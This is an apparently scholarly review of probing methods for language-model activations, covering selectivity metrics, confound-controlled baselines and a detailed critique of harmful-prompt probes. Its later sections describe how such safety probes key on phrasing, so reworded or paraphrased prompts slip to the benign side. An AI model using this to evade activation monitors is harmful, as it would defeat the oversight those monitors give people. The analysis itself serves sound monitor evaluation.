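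| Arrangement of objects (transformer) | 93.8% | 17.7% | 76.1 points | 0.93 |

The only imperfect probe has the highest selectivity. The parity probe is perfect but has the lowest selectivity, because guessing between two labels succeeds more often than guessing among six or eleven. These differences come from the baselines, not from how well the models represent each property.

Jiang's shuffle did establish the right baseline. With eleven possible bracket counts, blind guessing would score 9.1%, but some counts are more common at certain positions. The shuffle kept each list of labels in order, so the control probe could use this pattern to score 24.2%.

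Shuffling labels prompt by prompt can't reveal memorisation when the test set contains near copies of training prompts. Suppose 60 of 200 test prompts are near copies, and a probe has only memorised its training set. It gets those 60 right and half of the other 140, for an accuracy of 65%. After shuffling, near copies have unrelated labels, so the control scores about 50%. The probe appears to have a selectivity of 15 points, all from memorisation. Giving each group of near copies a single random label raises the control to 65% and reduces selectivity to zero.

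Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to show that the activations encode the target. Their reporting standards include control-task baselines, which are meant to separate genuine decodability from what they call spurious exploitation. But they define a control task as random labels assigned to inputs. When the inputs are balanced prompts that don't recur, accuracy on the control task is 50%, so a selectivity of 40 points means that the probe was 90% accurate on the real task. Selectivity then adds nothing to what the accuracy already shows about what the probe detects.

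### Reporting the gap

An accuracy difference is easy to understand, but its maximum depends on the control. When the control is at 50%, selectivity cannot exceed 50 points. When it is at 95%, the limit is 5. Proportional error reduction removes this ceiling by asking what share of the control's error the real probe eliminates:

PER = 1 − (probe error ÷ control error)

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, used this score for probes that predicted the coordinates and populations of cities and countries from their names. Kilometres and population counts have no natural maximum, so a plain difference would be hard to interpret. They reported ordinary selectivity for a separate yes/no task, predicting whether two countries share a border. Across six models, the probes scored 81% to 87% and the shuffled controls 49% to 52%. Selectivity, at 30 to 37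 points, again gave almost no information beyond accuracy.

When the score is an accuracy a and the control is at the chance level c, the same formula becomes

PER = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c)

This is the same as the chance-normalised accuracy that Jiang uses to compare tasks with different numbers of labels. It correctly gives both perfect probes in the table a score of 1.00.

A ratio can also mislead when the control does unusually badly. Liétard and colleagues found that a linear probe on GPT-2 had the best error reduction of the six models for country populations, 0.37, even though its error was the largest. GPT-2's control error was also high, which raised its score. The score can be negative. For the older Word2Vec vectors it was −0.24, which means the probe's error was 24% larger than the control's. Anyone who reports proportional error reduction should therefore give both errors.

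AUROC is better than accuracy for comparing a probe with its control when harmful prompts are rare. If 5% of prompts are harmful, a probe trained on shuffled labels will usually classify every prompt as harmless and reach 95% accuracy. A real probe with 97% accuracy then has a selectivity of only 2 points, although it makes 40% fewer errors than the control. The shuffled control's expected AUROC is 0.5 regardless of how many prompts are harmful. The AUROC difference is therefore the real probe's AUROC minus 0.5, with a maximum of 0.5, so it also adds no information to the original score. Doubling the difference gives a score from 0 to 1, equal to the proportional error reduction when error is defined as 1 minus AUROC.

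One shuffle is not enough, because a control can land some way from chance by luck. With 200 balanced test prompts, chance alone will often produce accuracies between 43% and 57%. Liétard and colleagues averaged ten shuffles, which steadies the estimate of the baseline but hides the spread. To test whether the real score beats chance, an experimenter can count how many of N shuffled probes do at least as well and calculate

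p = (count + 1) ÷ (N + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is about 0.09 with ten shuffles and 0.002 with 500. Jiang uses this formula with 500 random directions to test interventions. The p-value does not measure the uncertainty of the gap itself, which requires an interval from repeatedly resampling the test prompts, with near copies kept together, and preferably from several training splits too.

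The most useful report on a harm probe would give accuracy and AUROC with intervals, then the results of the attribute controls. It would list the shuffled control with the checks on procedure.

### Selectivity of an intervention

Researchers who alter activations use "selectivity" in another sense. An intervention is selective if it changes the target property and leaves other properties alone. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) distinguish this sense from Hewitt and Liang's and also measure completeness, which is how fully the intervention changes the target property.

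Their test case is BERT's choice of verb in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target property is the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy", and the non-target property is the number of the nearby noun, "keys". The researchers intervene on the subject's number and use separate validation probes to check both properties. They train these probes on sentences chosen so that the two properties are independent. Otherwise, the probe for the subject might rely partly on the nearby noun, which would confound the measurement of selectivity.

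When an intervention tries to switch the target to another value, the two scores are

completeness = 1 − δ(probabilities after, intended probabilities)

selectivity = 1 − δ(probabilities after, probabilities before) ÷ m

Completeness uses the validation probe for the target property, and selectivity uses the one for the non-target property. For a yes/no property, δ is the difference between two probabilities, and m is the largest change possible from the starting point. Suppose an intervention tries to switch a prompt from harmful to harmless. If the harm probe then gives "harmless" a probability of 0.8, completeness is 0.8. If the probability of "rude" meanwhile falls from 0.9 to 0.6, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67. When the aim is to remove a property, the intended probabilities are equal for all its values, and the formula rescales the distance so that completeness still runs from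 0 to 1.

Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into reliability, their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. The table gives each method's scores in BERT's final layer, at the setting that gave the best reliability.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches the value along linear directions | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
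| FGSM | Switches the value using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Switches the value using a nonlinear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Switches the value using a nonlinear probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes linear directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes linear directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was both complete and fully selective, and stronger settings generally damaged the nearby noun more. The three nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

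The low completeness of the removal methods is hard to interpret. The subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so the validation probes never saw activations like the ones that removing number produces. Canby and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the problem to the idea of removal itself. Their scores alone cannot show whether the information remained or the probes were unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

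Jiang's remedy is to train a fresh probe after the intervention. The standard procedure deletes the probe's direction, ŵ, from every activation:

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

Barez and colleagues give this same formula for amnesic probing, a method that removes a property and measures the effect on behaviour. They say a substantial fall in performance indicates that the removed information contributed to the behaviour. Jiang's results show that the information is usually still there after the removal. A new probe on the altered activations scored 1.000 for bracket counting in a transformer, the same as before, and 0.988 for parity in Mamba, a different type of sequence model, compared with 0.987 before. In 58 of 60 combinations of task, model and training run, the new score was within 0.02 of the original.

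For example, suppose a model stores the same property, y, twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting the direction the probe reads leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first number and stays the same if it uses the second. In both cases the property is still available, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

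To remove more of the information, Jiang used INLP, which fits a probe, deletes its direction, and repeats with a new probe. Deleting dozens of directions could harm any model, so Jiang also deleted random subspaces of the same size. For parity and the arrangement task, INLP removed 78% to 98% of the small models' accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while random deletions removed at most 4%. According to the main text, deleting a single direction had caused a drop of no more than 4.9%, which would have suggested that the models hardly used the information. An appendix gives much larger single-direction drops for parity, 19% and 32% in two of the architectures, so the size of the difference between the single-direction and INLP results is uncertain, though the INLP results themselves don't depend on the single-direction figures.

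INLP also has limits. In seven of those ten cases, at least some runs reached the cap of 100 deleted directions, often before a new probe fell to chance. Every bracket-counting run reached the cap, and because the layers have only 128 dimensions, deleting that many random directions also reduced the models' accuracy above chance by 31% to 64%. In one parity run, a new probe fell to chance after INLP deleted 23 directions, but the model still solved the task well. It may have used a nonlinear form of the information that no linear probe could detect.

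The comparison with random subspaces shows that INLP does more damage than arbitrary deletion would, but not that it leaves other properties intact. Directions that predict the target may also encode properties correlated with it. Checking this requires validation probes for these other properties, trained on data where the properties are independent of the target.

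## Control labels built to isolate one known confound

Shuffling labels at random breaks every link between them and the activations. An experimenter who suspects a particular confound can instead shuffle the labels in a way that preserves only their link to that confound. The control probe's score then shows how well a probe could do on the original task by detecting the confound alone.

### Position in a chain of thought

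A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) ran two small open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 25 reasoning tasks and saved the activations at every token of each chain. They then prompted the model to answer the same question without reasoning, and replaced its activation at the last prompt token with one saved from the chain. They labelled the saved activation "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. On average, 17% of LLaMA's activations and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

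Their probes predict this label from the saved activation, with a mean AUROC of 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen on held-out questions. But early activations in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could beat chance just by detecting position. Suppose 40 of 100 early activations and 10 of 100 late ones recover the answer. A probe that detects only position would rank every early activation above every late one, which gives an AUROC of 0.70.

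Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this. The origin control gives all activations at a position the same random label and keeps the overall share of recovering labels unchanged. To solve it, a probe must detect the position and learn its arbitrary label. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. In the example, 40 early activations and 10 late ones are still labeled as recovering, but which ones is random. A probe can learn only the success rate of each position, so the position-only probe again scores about 0.70 and its selectivity is zero.

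This table gives the mean AUROC over the 25 tasks at the layer the main text reports for each model.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control | Selectivity, origin | Selectivity, within-position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

The within-position control is the stricter test of whether position explains the probes' results, even though the probes outscore it by a wider margin. Random labels change abruptly from one position to the next, so a linear probe may fit them badly even if it easily follows a gradual decline in the real success rate. A low origin score therefore wouldn't rule position out. The within-position control keeps the real rates, so its scores of 0.55 and 0.53 directly estimate position's contribution, which is small.

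Within-position selectivity is positive for all 50 probes, but one of these values is uninformative. On a task about judging causes, Qwen's probe has an AUROC of 0.524 and its control happened to score below chance, at 0.482, which gives a selectivity of 0.042. Against the origin control, the same probe has a selectivity of −0.021. The other 49 within-position selectivities range from 0.138 to 0.401. If anything, they are slightly too low, because the control keeps the real label at any late position that only one chain in the batch reaches, where shuffling changes nothing.

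The within-position control also works when a probe trained on one task is tested on another. The real probes then average 0.663 for LLaMA and 0.630 for Qwen, while the control probes average 0.518 and 0.507. The origin control is useless here because the random labels for positions in one task are unrelated to those in another.

This design isolates only one confound, position. An activation saved just before the chain states its result may well be more likely to recover the answer, and a probe could learn to detect that moment. Shuffling labels within positions breaks this link too, so such a probe would still get a high selectivity. Position may also confound the study's intervention. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the recovering activations and the failed ones separately, then rotated the direct prompt's activation towards one of the two averages. LLaMA's accuracy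 was 80% with the recovering average and 9% with the failed one. They call the failed average a matched control that differs only in its label, but recovering activations tend to come earlier, so the two averages probably differ in position as well.

The same kind of shuffle would repair the control in the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, where harm and rudeness agree 80% of the time. Shuffling the harm labels separately within the rude and polite prompts keeps their overlap with rudeness. A probe on activations that encode only rudeness then scores 80% on both the real and the control labels, so its selectivity is zero instead of the misleading 30 points. Selectivity is 20 points if the activations encode both properties and 32 points if they encode only harm.

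Sometimes this kind of control shows that the suspected confound contributes almost nothing. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) probes a model of brain recordings and shuffles labels within each person, which leaves each person's share of positive labels unchanged. The probe scored 0.793 with the real labels and averaged 0.502 over 100 shuffles.

### When two sets of items differ in many ways

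Position is a single number that the experimenter knows for every activation. In Braun's problem, detecting texts that a model saw in training, the seen and unseen texts may differ in many ways at once. Alongside a random-label control, Braun therefore uses the strongest classifier he can build from surface differences. It combines four kinds of features:

- the average of the model's word vectors before any layer has processed them
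- counts of three- to five-character strings
- simple statistics such as length and the share of digits
- the probabilities that a separate, uncontaminated model gives to the text

The excess at a layer is what the probe adds:

excess = balanced accuracy of the probe − balanced accuracy of the surface classifier

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Braun reports the probe's excess over the surface classifier but does not use it as a test, because it depends on the size of the surface classifier. He simulated activations with no memory signal and tested the largest excess across layers. A valid test would give a false alarm about 5% of the time. The simulated test gave one 3% of the time with 96 surface features, 53% with 400, and 99% with 1,200. The larger classifier had to estimate more weights from the same number of texts, so its accuracy fell from 0.652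 to 0.570 and the probe appeared to outperform it. A harm probe can likewise beat a text classifier because the activations carry more information than the wording, or because the text classifier had too many features and too few prompts.

Braun's replacement compares the probe's scores across layers, using weights that add up to zero. If the probe scores 0.60, 0.70 and 0.60 at three layers, and the weights are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, the result is 0.10 whatever the surface classifier scored. However, a real signal of equal strength at every layer also cancels out. Surface differences can be easier to detect at some layers than at others, so Braun also estimates their effect at each layer and subtracts it. To make this estimate, Braun splits unseen texts into two groups that differ on a surface feature.

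This procedure found no contamination in real models. In the standard test set, the seen texts are older than the unseen ones, and the surface classifier alone scored about 0.86, so Braun draws no conclusion from the probe. On texts from the training and validation parts of one collection, the surface classifier scored 0.49 to 0.52, and all four tests were negative.

The most informative cases were models whose developers had inserted randomly chosen test questions into the training data 7 or 50 times. One of four tests gave p = 0.0075, but it was for the questions inserted 7 times, and more repetition should leave a stronger trace. The estimate of surface effects also varied more between random splits than the test statistic did under shuffled labels. Once Braun included that variation, p rose to 0.0745. These results leave no support for the claim that the probe detects memory, but they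 are weak evidence that models carry no signal of it, since in his simulations a poorly chosen surface feature cut the test's power from 0.83 to 0.45.

### Three controls for judgments of blame

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* probes five models for properties that affect how people assign blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the outcome. It uses three controls, each addressing a different explanation for a high score.

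The shuffled-label control stayed near chance in all five models, so label balance and the fitting procedure don't explain the scores. Wording could still explain them, because shuffling also breaks the link between wording and labels.

For the random-projection control, the researchers used random weights to compress each activation vector to 64 numbers, then trained the same kind of probe on the result. The full activations generally did better. This shows that the probe benefits from more than 64 random combinations of the activations, but it rules out very little. The compressed vectors still contain some of the original information, so their score isn't a chance baseline, and compression could also lower the accuracy of a probe that detects wording.

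The control based on character strings in the scenario text tests whether wording explains the probes' performance. The probes beat this control at most layers in the three larger models (4 to 8 billion parameters), but not consistently in the two smaller ones (1 and 1.5 billion), so wording could still explain the results there.

This comparison has a gap, because the main probes read activations after the model has written out its reasoning, just before it gives its judgment. If the model wrote that someone acted on purpose, the probe can detect this, while the text classifier receives only the scenario. The researchers also probed the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, and average balanced accuracy was slightly higher (73.8% compared with 71.1%), so the result does not require the written reasoning.

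The data split matters as much as the controls. For the scenarios built from templates, the researchers held out one type of setting at a time, such as every story set in a company. They also kept the Chinese and English versions in separate experiments so that no test story had a translation in the training data. These measures don't show whether the intention probe detects intention rather than duty. Testing that would require scoring the probe against the duty labels on stories where intention and duty are independent.

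### Balancing the word "not"

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, dealt with a confound in the wording of the sentences. To test whether models internally separate harmful statements from safe ones, they wrote matched pairs that differ by a negation. An invented example is "Beating a child is acceptable" and "Beating a child is not acceptable". If the safe version always contained "not", a probe could succeed by detecting that word.

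In the main negation dataset, "not" appears in 52.8% of the 625 harmful statements and 47.5% of the 625 safe ones, so labeling a statement harmful whenever it contains "not" would be right only 52.6% of the time. Because each statement is the negation of its partner, the pairs also roughly balance every other word, including words the researchers had not considered as confounds. A probe has to combine "not" with the rest of the sentence to do much better than chance.

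The probe itself is unusual because it trains without harm labels. The researchers add "Yes" and "No" to each statement, and training pushes the probe's two scores to add up to one and to move away from 0.5. The score for "Yes" is meant to approximate how far the model treats the statement as true. Writing S for the safe statement and H for the harmful one, they calculate a contradiction index:

CI = S(yes) × H(yes) + S(no) × H(no)

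This is low when the probe accepts one statement and rejects the other. If S(yes) is 0.9 and H(yes) is 0.1, and each "No" score is one minus the "Yes" score, CI is 0.18. A second measure, polar consistency, compares accepting the safe statement with rejecting the harmful one:

PC = ±½ [(S(yes) − H(no))² + (S(no) − H(yes))²]

The sign is negative if the "Yes" and "No" versions favour opposite statements. A consistent model has a PC near zero, but so does a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, so PC is hard to interpret without CI and accuracy.

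Sadiekh and colleagues built the control dataset by replacing every "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". A probe that detects only whether a marker is present should do as well as before, because "ttt" appears wherever "not" did. In the larger models, the replacement changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average. Switching from negated pairs to a mixed set that also includes reworded pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The measures therefore depend on the word "not" itself, which is more than the presence of a marker in its place.

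Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that the signals reflect knowledge that the models truly encode. The control supports the narrower claim that the probe depends on negation. Replacing "not" removes the difference in meaning between the two statements, so any method that relies on meaning should fail on the new data. An unfamiliar string might also disturb the activations, although the researchers report similar behaviour with other strings, especially in larger models. Separation was often modest, with accuracy reaching 75% in only 28% of the larger models' layers on the two main datasets.

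More seriously, a well-trained model would reject most of the harmful statements, such as claims that one group is inferior, as false and would accept most of the safe ones. The probing method was originally designed to find truth. A probe that detects truth or social approval instead of harm would pass both the "ttt" test and the control that balances "not".

### A procedure for harm probes

Together, these designs suggest a procedure, which can be illustrated with truth as the suspected confound.

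1. **Name the confound and label it.** Each statement gets a truth label as well as a harm label, and the experimenter measures how often the two agree before training anything.
2. **Cross the two labels.** The data need true and false statements in both classes. A working recipe for a poison gas is harmful and true, and "Canberra is in Austria" is harmless and false. If a full crossing is impossible, shuffling harm labels within each truth class at least measures what truth contributes.
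3. **Train the same kind of probe on each label.** Both probes should use the same layer, training items and settings. If the truth probe fails, truth is unlikely to explain the harm probe's score, at least in a form that this kind of probe can detect.
4. **Test on held-out discordant items.** Here these are the harmful truths and the harmless falsehoods, if the harm probe might be detecting falsehood. Paraphrases, translations and prompts from one template should all be on the same side of the split.
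5. **Report cross-prediction.** The crossed set allows this in both directions, for the harm probe and the truth probe.

How often two crossed labels agree depends on how often each is positive. If a share p of items is positive on one label and q on the other, independent labels agree at a rate of pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). When both shares are 80%, this rate is 68%, and pushing it down toward 50% would make the labels negatively correlated. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) trains models on another model's choices between two options, and builds control choices that match the real ones on half the items. It also balances them within bands of difficulty, so differences in difficulty can't produce the result.

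The procedure cannot control for a confound that nobody has identified. A text classifier covers many surface features, but as Braun acknowledges, outperforming the classifier shows only that the probe did better than the features the classifier included. Testing on new sources of prompts helps if the unknown confound varies between sources. In research on training data, experimenters can randomly choose which texts the model sees, which balances both known and unknown confounds. But they can't randomly assign harmfulness to a prompt, because it depends on the prompt's content.

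The procedure also fails when a crossed cell is empty. If every harmful prompt comes from one dataset and every harmless prompt from another, there are no discordant items, and no reweighting or choice of metric can separate harm from source. The experimenter has to collect the missing prompts or claim only that the probe separates the two datasets. Some cells are empty by definition. For example, every request to plan violence is about violence. A probe for such requests can still be tested on harmless questions about violence, such as a historian's. This can show that the probe detects more than the topic, but not that it would work if the topic were absent.

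## Harmful-prompt probes that read wording

Researchers often train a harm probe on harmful prompts from one public dataset and harmless prompts from another, which leaves no discordant items. In *False Sense of Security* (2025; conference version July 2026), Wang, Wei and colleagues concluded that such probes mostly detect the phrasing of a request and a few alarming words.

### Testing on new sources

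The study covers seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues saved the last token's activations in the last layer. Their probe is a support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training items of either class. Kumar and colleagues proved that this kind of training can make a probe use a correlated attribute even when the target alone would be enough.

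The harmful prompts came from seven datasets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and ForbiddenQuestions. The harmless ones came from two sets of general instructions, Alpaca and Dolly, and two sets of factual questions. Each dataset contributed at most 500 prompts. When the researchers combined one harmful and one harmless dataset and held out a fifth of the prompts for testing, accuracy was consistently above 98%.

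They then trained probes on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca and tested them on other datasets. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as harmful. A perfect probe would have 0% in the Dolly column and 100% in the other two.

| Model | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.4% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
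| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.8% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

The probe on Gemma 3 27B was 99.4% accurate on held-out prompts from its own sources but detected none of the HarmBench prompts. Probes trained on another harmful dataset, BeaverTailsEval, did better but detected only 11% to 31% of HarmBench and 12% to 43% of AdvBench.

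Sentence form may explain part of the failure. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that had learned to separate questions from commands would do well on held-out prompts from its own sources but classify most HarmBench prompts as harmless. Sentence form can't explain all of the failure, because Dolly contains many questions and the probes flagged few of its prompts.

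### What a single threshold hides

HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so accuracy on it is recall, the share of harmful prompts that score above the probe's threshold. The 99.4% figure comes from a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. A fall from 99.4% to 0.0% could therefore mean that the probe no longer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, or only that scores from the new source shifted below the old threshold.

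The published figures constrain the AUROC only loosely. For Gemma 3 27B, 10.2% of Dolly prompts scored above the threshold and no HarmBench prompt did. Those Dolly prompts therefore scored higher than every HarmBench prompt, so the AUROC between the two sets is at most 0.898. It could be anywhere from 0, which would be a completely reversed ranking, to 0.898, which would be a fairly good one.

The Dolly column does count against the most charitable reading. Six of the seven probes flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly prompts than of harmful HarmBench prompts. Moving the threshold wouldn't change the order of the scores, so the highest-scoring Dolly prompts would still rank above nearly all of HarmBench. But the two datasets differ in style as well as in harm, so a fairer test would compute the AUROC between harmful and harmless prompts written in the same style.

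### What word counts can show

Wang and colleagues next compared the probes with a classifier that receives only the text. Multinomial Naive Bayes counts how often each word occurs in the harmful and harmless training prompts, then scores a new prompt by adding up the evidence from its words:

score = log[P(harmful) ÷ P(harmless)] + Σ n(w) · log[P(w | harmful) ÷ P(w | harmless)]

Here n(w) is the number of times word w occurs in the prompt. If "bomb" makes up one in 1,000 words of harmful prompts and one in 100,000 words of harmless ones, each occurrence adds log 100, or about 4.6. The classifier ignores word order, but Wang and colleagues also ran versions that count two- and three-word phrases. A phrase such as "how to" reflects the form of a request as well as its topic.

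On held-out prompts from the training sources, these classifiers scored between 0.84 and 1.00, mostly above 0.95. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes may also rely on surface patterns. But a text baseline can show only that the wording is enough to separate these prompts, and the probes could still be using something else.

The problem is common in public safety data. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that a word-count classifier has an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on each of 14 such datasets. The paper concludes that words alone separate the labels of each dataset. That conclusion is too strong at the bottom of the range, where the classifier wrongly ranks 30% of pairs of examples with opposite labels.

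Word-count classifiers do worse when vocabulary is less predictive of the label. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), the AUROC of a classifier for toxic text falls from 0.904 to 0.751 when the test set excludes its main cue words, and to 0.706 when the vocabulary is balanced between the classes. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, balancing the vocabulary lowers the AUROC from 0.982 to 0.828. The jailbreak classifier couldn't be tested without its 50 strongest cue words, because excluding them removed every jailbreak from the test set.

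A text classifier is still a sensible minimum for a probe to beat. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that its best layer outperforms both a majority guess and a text classifier. Braun's simulations showed that the gap between the probe and the text classifier depends on how good the classifier is. Choosing the best of many layers also favours the probe.

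### Harmless prompts in a harmful form

Wang and colleagues' most informative control uses harmless prompts that are worded like harmful ones. To create these "cleaned prompts", as they call them, they had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, replace the dangerous content in harmful prompts and keep the rest of the sentence the same. For instance, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the cleaned prompts as benign.

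The paper describes accuracy on cleaned prompts inconsistently. In one passage, it predicts a probe that really detects harm would be less accurate on them, and a table caption describes the probes' accuracy on them as high. The later analysis makes clear that this accuracy is the share of cleaned prompts that the probe correctly classifies as benign. Across three models, four harmful datasets and two harmless ones, that share was between 8% and 37%, so the probes classified 63% to 92% of cleaned prompts as harmful.

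The researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts, keeping the harmless meaning but changing the phrasing and sentence structure. The table shows results for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set.

| Model and harmful dataset | Accuracy on original data | Cleaned prompts called harmful | Paraphrased cleaned prompts called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
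| Gemma 3 4B, HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

This is much better evidence than the word counts, because it concerns the probes themselves. Most of the prompts stayed on the harmful side without the harmful content, and nearly all of them moved to the benign side when the phrasing changed. Content did have some effect, since swapping the dangerous words moved roughly a quarter of the prompts in the table to the benign side.

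The design doesn't test harmful content in new phrasing. It covers harmful content only in the original phrasing, and harmless content in both the original and the new phrasing. If the probes also classified paraphrased harmful prompts as benign, they would be detecting little except phrasing. If they still flagged those prompts, they would be responding to either content or phrasing, which would be a much less damaging result for someone who wants to catch dangerous requests.

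Memorisation could also contribute. All the published accuracies for cleaned HarmBench prompts are multiples of 0.5%, which fits the full set of 200 prompts but not a held-out fifth, where each prompt would account for 2.5 points. Wang and colleagues therefore seem to have tested the probes on cleaned versions of the prompts used to train them. "How to make a bread" is a near copy of a training item labelled harmful, and a probe that had memorised the item might flag the copy. A paraphrase resembles the training item less, so memorisation could also explain the recovery. Testing the probes on cleaned versions of only held-out prompts would distinguish the two explanations.

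GPT-4o was told to choose substitutes that look or sound like the original words, with "book" for "bomb" and "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as examples. Some cleaned prompts are therefore odd English, unlike anything in the harmless training data. The paraphrases may have the opposite bias, since an earlier OpenAI model wrote the Alpaca instructions and GPT-4o's paraphrases could resemble them in style.

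The threshold also matters, because a cleaned prompt may score far below its original and still be above the boundary. Wang and colleagues plotted the activations along the two directions in which they vary most, and the cleaned prompts fell among the harmful ones. Harm could still lie along another direction with less variation, but the training data would not have led the probe to it, because no harmless training prompt had the form of a harmful one. The remedy is to include harmless prompts of that form in training, though their effect varies with the language of the prompts.

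### Whether the model can tell the difference

These results concern what the probes learned, and the models may still represent harm well. Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was malicious. The models answered correctly for 96.5% to 99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts and at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly prompts. Wang and colleagues infer from this that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use that knowledge.

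The comparison has two weaknesses. The paper reports these answers only for the original datasets, not for the cleaned prompts. Word counts also work well on the original datasets, so a model that relied on alarming words could do almost as well. Asking the question also changes what the model computes. A model may work out a verdict when asked but not have one in its activations at the end of a bare prompt, where the probes are applied.

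Changing the type of probe made little difference. On Gemma 3 4B, logistic regression and a small neural network matched the support vector machine's 99.0% accuracy on the original data, and all three classified only about 23% to 30% of cleaned prompts correctly. Probes on the first layer scored 94% to 98% on held-out data from their own sources. Little combining of words into meanings has happened by that layer, so its high score is consistent with the view that wording alone is nearly enough to classify prompts in these datasets.

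The probes also fail on models that haven't been taught to refuse. Wang and colleagues repeated the AdvBench test on base models, which have learned only to predict text. They say that the chat versions did marginally better, but in their results this is true only of Gemma, with recall of 34.2% for the chat version and 33.1% for the base version. The base versions of Llama and Qwen did better than the chat versions, by 5.0 and 2.3 points.

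### Alarming words in safe requests

As a last control, Wang and colleagues used XSTest, a set of prompts that Röttger and colleagues designed to identify models that refuse too much. It contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, many of which use alarming words in a harmless sense, as in "How can I kill a Python process?". It also contains 200 unsafe prompts that use the same words in a harmful sense, as in "How can I kill a person?".

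The probes classified 40% to 80% of the safe prompts as harmful. Wang and colleagues attribute this to trigger words such as "kill". But many of these prompts are short "how" questions, a form that is common in harmful datasets, so both kinds of wording could contribute to the errors. The result also covers only the safe half of XSTest, so it doesn't show whether the probes can distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones. A probe that flags 60% of the safe prompts is a poor filter, but it still distinguishes the two groups if it flags 95% of the unsafe prompts, and it has learned nothing relevant if it flags 60% of those too.

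In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used both halves for training and testing. The probes are logistic regressions on activations averaged over the last eight tokens of each prompt, in four base models. To keep a probe from benefiting from familiar alarming words, Tsatsos merged the prompt types into eight groups, each with safe and unsafe prompts that share such words. Tsatsos then tested on each group in turn after training on the other seven.

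Under these conditions the probes reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931. The best text classifier, which used strings of three to five characters, reached 0.728, and prompt length alone reached 0.508, no better than chance. Every probe outperformed the text classifier on every group. Harm probes can therefore do more than match words when their training data contain alarming words in both classes.

Tsatsos then trained the same kind of probe on all of XSTest and tested it on an independent set of prompts. The set contains 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts, both from the OR-Bench benchmark, and 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. AUROC in the table measures how well each probe separates the toxic prompts from the harmless ones that sound harmful. The last three columns give the share of prompts that each probe flagged at its default threshold of zero.

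| Base model | AUROC, XSTest (text: 0.728) | AUROC, OR-Bench (text: 0.640) | Toxic flagged | Harmless but alarming flagged | Ordinary flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% | 0% |

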